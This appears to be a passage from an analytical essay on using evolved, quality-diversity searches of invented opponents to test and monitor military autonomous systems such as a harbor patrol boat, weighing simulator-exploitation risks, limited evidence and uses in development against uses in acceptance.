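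For systems that change in service, the paper recommends that test evidence expire under stated conditions and that a named party be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. It also suggests keeping a frozen copy of the system as certified and comparing its responses with those of the system in service on the same sample of live inputs. The harbor team could run part of its archive against both copies of the boat's software every month. If the copy in service started to miss intruders that the frozen one caught, the team would know the original results no longer applied.

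The paper's conclusions are mostly inferences from published documents and about a dozen interviews, with no experiments. The paper notes that classified programs may already have closed some of the gaps. The eight assumptions are therefore more useful as a checklist for planning a test than as proof that a particular military test is inadequate.

### Whether to use invented opponents now

The main argument for starting now is that the usual alternative, a script the test team writes for the opposing side, is also invented and reflects what its writers expect. *Are You REDy?* argues that surprise often comes from this failure of imagination, and cites Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise with more than 13,500 personnel. The opposing commander won major victories in the opening hours, after which the organizers restarted the exercise and restricted what the opposing force could do. A search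 does not favor the planned outcome in this way, but whoever sets its limits can restrict it just as tightly.

Another argument for these methods is that the harbor search and all its reruns take about 77 hours on 100 processors, which is little compared with a series of trials on the water. Testers also don't need to build the tools from scratch, because the Swiss defense procurement agency has already funded GAME and the Norwegian simulator's source code is public. Waiting for full validation of these methods would leave testers using their current scripts, which nobody has validated either.

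The argument against using such a search is that it will exploit any gap between the simulation and the world. Engebråten and colleagues saw this when they first measured exploration by the average number of visits. Evolution produced drones that moved back and forth between two squares, which raised the average without exploring the area, so the researchers switched to the median. An intruder in the harbor could likewise succeed only because the simulated radar handles waves badly. With 100,000 candidates, the search is quite likely to find such a flaw, and the failure would recur in every rerun because the flaw is in the simulator itself.

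Repairing the patrol boat against an unrealistic threat could also make its detector worse at ordinary tasks, as happened to some robot models retrained on difficult cases. Another risk is that a large archive, such as a colorful grid of 1,000 cells, may look more authoritative than it is. Richard and colleagues warn that test results can satisfy the requirements of a process without justifying any conclusion about the system in the field.

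There is little evidence that invented opponents resemble real ones. According to *Are You REDy?*, GhostPlay's simulated opponents developed one form of coordination two years before observers first saw it in battle. That is encouraging, but a single match picked out afterward could be a coincidence, and the article does not report how many of the simulated behaviors have never appeared in battle. The research center behind GhostPlay also funded the article. The article states that it is too early to tell whether another simulated behavior would succeed in combat.

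These objections are stronger against using an archive to accept a system than against using it to find faults. An engineer who traces an elite to a flaw in the simulated radar loses a few hours but improves the simulator. If an official accepts the boat because the search found few failures, the same flaw could let it enter service with a real weakness. It makes sense to use such tools now during development, alongside scripts by experienced officers, and to require field confirmation before an elite counts for or against acceptance. An archive for a real system would also list ways to defeat that system, so the team would have to protect the archive as carefully as any other record of the system's weaknesses.

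A test range could compare harbor officers and a QD search directly by giving both the same simulator, working time and number of runs on the water, then counting how many distinct failures from each occurred with the real boat. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an archive of adversaries.
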